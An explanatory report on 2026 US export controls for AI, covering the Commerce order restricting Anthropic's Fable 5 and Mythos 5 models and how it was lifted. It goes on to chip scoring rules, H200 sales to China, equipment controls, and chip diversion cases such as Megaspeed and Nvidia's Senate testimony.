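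Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's own law firm. It apparently dropped the suit before any ruling, so the legality of the order is still undecided. Legion had sued eleven days after the order, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. The government can use a short-lived order like this to get what it wants from a company before a judge has time to review it.

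### Costs and concessions

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", a figure that probably counts everyone who could have used the model. These people could still use Anthropic's older models, so most of them lost quality rather than the whole service. A company like Legion, which had built a product around Fable, had more to lose.

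The order also hurt people who defend computer systems, which can easily happen when a government tries to keep a tool from attackers. Only organizations doing defensive work had approved access to Mythos 5, the stronger version, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that its removal set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

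The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though some critics overstate how many. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at American labs, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule exempts.

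The government's action led Anthropic to train an additional classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Fable passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained of worse performance in the days after Fable returned.

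It is doubtful that the order made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order closed off a method whose results attackers could get from other models, including Kimi, which Lutnick's letter could not restrict.

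Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It agreed to report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary standard for the industry. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to future models. Lutnick mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" in his June 26 letter but did not elaborate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises were a condition of lifting the order.

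### Foreign interest in other models

Foreign developers used the shutdown in their advertising almost immediately. On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised customers access without borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, offered its Fugu Ultra model as a way to get frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

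Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all of these announcements as responses to the order. The order may have affected when the developers announced their models and how they described them, but training a competitive model takes time, so work on GLM-5.2 must have begun before it. None of the announcements is evidence that a customer left Anthropic.

The usage figures that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite do not measure switching either. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. This growth was well under way before June, and the models' price could explain much of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, but they do not show that the shutdown influenced either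 choice. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing customers' use of Anthropic's models and rival models in the weeks before and after June 12.

Still, the worry behind the advertising is reasonable, because a foreign bank or hospital that relies on a hosted American model now knows that Washington can remove it without warning. A downloaded model keeps working whatever Washington decides. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, wrote that the episode angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. If many customers eventually move to models that American companies can't switch off, orders of this kind will affect fewer people each time.

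### No published standard

The order took effect within hours. By comparison, the European Commission was still assessing in December OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about accidents they had disclosed in the summer. American officials could act quickly because Anthropic hosts the models and because an is-informed letter requires no hearing or published reasoning. The total shutdown was also hard to evade, whereas foreigners could have lied about their nationality if Anthropic had tried to sort users by it.

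The drawback of this speed was that no other developer could tell what would trigger the next letter. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, raised this with Lutnick in a letter from Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. When Lutnick eased the order on June 26, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but other companies can't test their own models against that phrase.

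The lack of a standard also makes favoritism hard to rule out. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. These facts do not show that the order was a punishment, since Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. A published test that applied to every developer would have made favoritism easier to check for.

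The order may have influenced other releases. On the day Lutnick eased it, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit and that it was short-term. The government had just shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

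BIS could set a standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency use 0Y521, a holding category on the export control list, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers could then check a model against those features before releasing it.

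## How do export controls on AI chips work?

BIS has a published standard for restricting chips, though it had none for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before signing a contract, a company can calculate a chip's score and look up the destination to find out whether it needs a license. The controls also cover the memory inside AI chips, the factories that make the chips, and the machines in those factories.

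### From statute to license

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It applies them through the EAR, which list controlled items and set license requirements by destination and reason for control, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. A new chip rule, like an is-informed letter, can take effect the day it appears.

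An exporter first checks whether the EAR apply to the item. They cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and some goods made abroad. The exporter then classifies the item by ECCN. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, with the 3 standing for electronics and the A for hardware. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips.

Next, the exporter looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 consists of those under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Since 2023, advanced AI chips have also needed a license for most countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The exporter also has to check the customer and the intended use. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations and requires a license to send them items that others can receive without one. It also bars certain military uses. BIS can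 add a license requirement that appears in none of these lists by sending a company an "is-informed" letter.

If the exporter needs a license, BIS reviews the application together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from a refusal, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. Case-by-case review has no such presumption. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the license requirement.

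A person who willfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and can take away a company's right to export. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a license.

### Chips made abroad with American technology

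Seagate had made those drives outside the United States, but BIS had authority over them under the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign-made goods. To be covered, an item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a listed destination or customer. For AI chips, the listed destinations include China and the other D:5 countries, and the rule also covers companies headquartered there.

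Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and hires TSMC to make it in Taiwan. No American company is a party to the sale, but TSMC's production lines contain American machines, so TSMC needs a US license to send the chip to China if the chip exceeds the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes making these chips without US technology, software or tools as "extremely challenging", so the rule covers nearly all such chips.

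Enforcement is easier against companies that rely on American suppliers and customers. TSMC relies on both, and it stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 after BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's own Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating the EAR, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology. But BIS cannot inspect factories in China, and Huawei was already on the Entity List, so the US had few penalties left to threaten it with.

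### How BIS scores a chip

BIS decides whether 3A090 covers a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same TPP for both. If the results differ, the highest counts. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Sales material often lists twice as many operations per second by assuming that the chip can skip half of the calculations, but BIS does not count the skipped ones.

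If the rule used only TPP, a buyer could easily get around it by combining many small chips that each score below the threshold. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the silicon dies made with advanced transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote 3A090 to combine the two measures. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful data-center chips, namely those with either:

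- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker data-center chips with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For some chips in the second paragraph, an exporter can notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a license.

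Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit just under these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with this TPP would be controlled.

The H20 is still a useful AI chip because TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100, although it does less than a sixth as much arithmetic. It is therefore much better suited to running models than to training them. BIS added a limit on memory bandwidth when it changed the policy for China in January 2026.

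| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of exports from the US to China after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 3A090 thresholds; license required by letter since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Under 3A090.a; eligible for case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Under 3A090.a; eligible for case-by-case review |
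| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Under 3A090.a; eligible for case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Under 3A090.a; presumption of denial |

### Policy changes from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power calculated much like today's TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept nearly all the processing power of the A100 and H100. BIS later concluded that chips outside the rule could train models almost as well as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it dropped the connection threshold and added one for performance density, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

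In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions, while arms-embargoed countries, including China, remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries received quotas measured in total processing performance (TPP). The basic quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* exempts smaller orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, or about 1,700 H100s.

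The quotas were meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, but they also restricted friendly governments that wanted to build data centers. When the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule in May 2025, the older license requirements for China and the other D-group countries continued to apply.

The administration was initially stricter on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, even though the chip was below the published thresholds. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, and it received the first ones in August. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia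 could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

### Conditions for selling the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, moved some chips for users in China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The TPP and bandwidth limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the notice lists as an example alongside the H200.

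Exporters still need a license, and they have to provide evidence on several points:

- **American supply.** Sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for American customers' chips.
- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau, in total TPP since it went on sale, must not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
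- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must check a sample from every shipment on American soil.
- **Customers.** The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user or be on the Entity List, and must describe its physical security.
- **Remote users.** The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

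The volume cap limits sales of a chip to China to half of its US sales, so Nvidia can't design a chip only for China, as it did with the H20. The cap does little to protect an American lead, though, because it compares sales of a single chip model. American companies may buy few H200s once better chips are available, but their earlier purchases still increase the number China can buy.

The testing requirement also brings the chips through American customs, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the favorable policy applies only to exports from the United States. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China remain under a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centers in most other countries.

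The conditions on remote users predate a broader November 2026 rule on remote access. They are probably the hardest conditions to check, because American officials cannot easily see who logs in to a data center in Shanghai. BIS says it will routinely verify exporters' certifications, but exporters get much of the information from buyers.

One condition also covers AI models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its cloud customers may transfer those models' weights to a user the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, from training a Qwen model on licensed H200s and publishing the weights. BIS did not explain how this fits with its general policy of not controlling published weights.

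### How many H200s reached China?

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, or about one million in total if all ten have the same allowance. Under the volume cap, Nvidia would have to ship two million H200s to American customers before it could export that many.

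Deliveries were far smaller. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August. By early November, several major internet companies had received similar numbers, according to an anonymous source (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). If every approved company had received 10,000, the total would be 100,000, so probably tens of thousands entered the mainland through official channels.

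The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to use Chinese chips where they can, especially for inference. AsiaOne reports that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Buyers wanted more, and in late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

Two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said that another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already been exported. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The article also reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on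 October 25. That would be only $4,000 for each chip in the stockpile. At a more realistic price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and did not expect any sales there in the next quarter. She did not explain why. Nvidia can afford to wait, because licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue it reported for the same quarter. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered a substitute, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which is weaker but needs no such license. They ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

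### Factories and memory

A ban on finished chips would achieve less if Chinese companies could order equally good ones from a foreign factory. A contract chipmaker, or foundry, may not know what it is making, because a customer can understate a chip's performance or have another company package several dies into a stronger product. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier and had apparently made the die for another Chinese company.

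BIS had given foundries a warning sign to look for: a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. In January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now assume that any chip made with roughly 16-nanometer technology or better falls under 3A090.a, unless one of three exceptions applies:

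- BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the designer meets criteria for authorization.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the transistor count.

This test is more practical than asking a foundry to calculate TPP. The foundry knows which production process it used and can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die, but its contract may forbid it to study the customer's design.

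Since December 2024, BIS has also controlled high-bandwidth memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimeter, a threshold that every type in production at the time exceeded. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the foreign direct product rule extends the control to them. The control applies to memory sold separately, to stop Chinese companies from buying it for their own processors. Memory already attached to a chip, such as an H20 or H200, falls under the rules for the whole chip instead.

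### Chipmaking machines

The controls on chipmaking machines work partly through technical lists, as chip controls do. BIS controls any lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers, which includes all extreme ultraviolet machines. For the older deep ultraviolet machines, it calculates the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

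Numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers. Immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon, have an aperture of about 1.35. At a wavelength of 193 nanometers, their smallest feature is about 36 nanometers, which is below the rule's limit of 45. A machine without water has an aperture of about 0.93 and a smallest feature of 52 nanometers, so this part of the rule doesn't cover it. The main control covers an immersion machine only if it can also align one pattern on top of another to within 1.5 nanometers. Factories without extreme ultraviolet machines need this precision because they have to build up fine patterns in several exposures. A separate entry covers machines with alignment errors of up to 2.4 nanometers.

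BIS also restricts what equipment is used for. A machine that is legal to sell to a factory making simple chips may need a license for sale to one making advanced chips. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a license to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when the equipment is foreign. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists some equipment, technology for older generations of chips, and staff training among the parts of the supply chain still open to China.

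McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that controls that target particular factories and companies cannot keep up with China's construction and complicated corporate structures. He recommended country-wide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. Regulators would no longer need to find out what each factory makes, but equipment makers would also lose sales to Chinese factories that make only older chips.

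### The Netherlands, Japan and the MATCH Act

The United States could not enforce these controls alone, because ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, Nikon and other important suppliers are Japanese. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld a license after American pressure in 2019. After talks with Washington, Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September. The Dutch government extended its controls to two older immersion models in 2024.

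The American and allied rules still differ. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. An American company may therefore lose a sale that a Dutch or Japanese competitor can legally make. Allied controls also do less to stop foreign engineers from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own.

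The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would pressure allies to close these gaps. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports that Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it with Representative Michael Baumgartner on April 2, 2026. Allies with large chip industries would have 150 days to align their controls on China with Washington's. After that, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself.

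Washington has leverage over ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet machines use light sources developed by its subsidiary in San Diego. But the Dutch government objects to American law applying to Dutch exports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). The Dutch may still give way, since they also criticized American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own controls that year. If they refuse, Washington would have to punish a company that the American chip industry depends on.

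Congress is attaching the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so BIS could no longer allow them by changing its review policy, as it did for the H200. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on December 3. The House text included all three acts by December 8, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

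## How do Chinese developers still get restricted computing power?

Chinese developers get restricted computing power without BIS's permission in three main ways. Smugglers divert chips to China through third countries. Chinese companies buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, which install them in data centers abroad. Chinese companies also rent time on chips that somebody else owns.

Diverting a controlled chip to China has been illegal since the controls began. Exporters have needed a license to sell to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary since November 2023, although many came to doubt this after May 2025. Renting computing power was mostly legal until BIS restricted it on November 19, 2026. Politicians and journalists often call all three "smuggling", so a large figure for smuggling may include legal leases.

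### Diversion through third countries

In a typical diversion case, a company in a country with easier access to chips orders servers, and the servers or their chips end up in China. Tom's Hardware describes schemes in which people misdeclared shipments, bought through shell companies, or removed chips from servers after an inspection.

One of the largest prosecutions involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). 3DTested puts the value of the hardware they allegedly smuggled at $2.5 billion. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 50,000 chips.

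Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore opened its own fraud investigation into shipments of Nvidia servers after an anonymous tip. Minister K. Shanmugam did not name a Chinese buyer and said the case was not directly tied to US export controls. A government can therefore act against some of these schemes under its own fraud law, even if it has no duty to enforce American rules.

Researchers have also found traces of diversion in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These chips were part of much larger contracts,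 and most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defense industry.

### How many chips reached China?

The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. Assuming the higher figure, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly one million H100s, which would cost about $30 billion at $30,000 each. The number would be lower if many of the chips were Blackwells, which are newer and draw more power.

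SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving the countries that make them with the number in known data centers outside China. It consistently finds that more chips leave than those data centers hold. However, this gap includes any chips that are in warehouses, in transit or in data centers the firm has missed.

SemiAnalysis also uses customs statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The difference is mostly because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only China counts it as trade between Taiwan and China. The ratio therefore shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but not that they contain restricted chips, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers.

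Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate from public trade data alone that at least $11 billion of suspicious trade took place in 2026. They believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, but American figures are especially hard to interpret because legally licensed H200s also have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

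| Source | What it measures | Method | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | Shipments, known data centers, customs data and private sources | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Outsiders cannot check the private data |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspicious server trade in 2026 | Customs statistics | At least $11 billion | The customs code includes ordinary servers |
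| 3DTested | Hardware in the Super Micro case | Criminal charges | $2.5 billion | An allegation about one group |
| C4ADS | 50 shipments, 2023–2025 | Trade records | $13.4 million | Misses shipments whose records do not name the chip |
| C4ADS | Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | Chinese government records | 56 chips, $1.7 million | Covers about six months of public records |

C4ADS's two counts total about $15 million, roughly 1/2,000 of the value implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate. If the Super Micro charges are true, a single scheme moved more than 150 times as much hardware as C4ADS found. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the total, so its work is best read as proof that diversion happens.

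SemiAnalysis's figure is plausible, but it depends partly on private sources, and the firm sells the supply-chain data behind it. The public evidence supports a total in the billions of dollars but does not establish whether the number of chips is closer to 100,000 or a million.

### Megaspeed

A Chinese company that wants to own chips abroad can set up a foreign subsidiary, but since 2023 the license requirement has depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. An openly Chinese subsidiary in Singapore therefore still needs a license. A company that hides its Chinese owners might still be able to buy chips.

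Officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, did this. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. Senator Cotton's office (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese state-owned company, in an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary.

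The timing of Megaspeed's change of ownership drew suspicion. In November 2023, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, transferred it to a newly formed Singapore company. The US had tightened its rules on companies headquartered in China three weeks earlier. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Exporters shipped them without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

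The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* reports, citing three people with direct knowledge, that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang in 2022, months before the first chip controls took effect.

AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that internal records from 2024 and 2025 show $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to controls on China. Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, was involved in some of the largest contracts. One entry records a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. At about $3.45 million each, the systems were probably full racks of 72 chips, so the Blackwell order alone would cover about 32,000 chips.

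Megaspeed's critics make three separate accusations, and the evidence for each is different:

- **It sent chips to China.** This would be diversion. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, but US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware.
- **It was secretly a Chinese company.** Its suppliers would then have needed licenses. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish who controlled the company.
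- **It supplied computing power to Alibaba.** The contracts support this, although they do not identify who finally used the chips. If Megaspeed was really Singaporean and the chips stayed outside China, renting them to Alibaba was probably legal at the time.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

The official response was slow. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A supplier's refusal to sell does little if its customers can resell, and McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after that.

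BIS added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. They now need a license for anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say diversion had occurred. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026) reports that Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to fight the listing. Singapore and the United States were still investigating Megaspeed when Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) was written.

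### Jensen Huang's testimony

In November 2026, press reports said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang. He resigned and returned 11 days later. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Reuters could not verify the reports.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records hostile opening statements from both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said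 that Huang had lied to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators, to justify Nvidia's sales to China.

Huang conceded to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports. He also said he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025. This date may become important because in March 2026 Warren and the Republican Jim Banks had asked Commerce to investigate whether Huang's earlier remarks about smuggling had misled officials who granted Nvidia export licenses.

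Huang (2026) was more careful in his prepared remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and had never given Alice Huang confidential information. But the legal question is broader than what Nvidia believed, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of diversion, which officials can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Investigators will therefore want to know what Nvidia's staff thought of a new cloud company with almost no money and a huge order from Alibaba.

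Senators also failed to learn how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. They asked Huang repeatedly, and McGuire calls his answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang argued that he could not be accountable for companies that bought chips from Nvidia's customers. McGuire considers the affair a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, whether or not the company knew of any diversion, and wants investigators to trace every shipment through Nvidia's customers to a particular data center.

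Huang said Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. He has a point, since Nvidia cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or compel a buyer to name its owners, but the company also profits from the sales it is supposed to check.

### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

By early 2026, exporters were unsure whether they needed a license to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A 2023 requirement had covered these sales, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part on the most powerful chips into its own worldwide license requirement. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to those chips.

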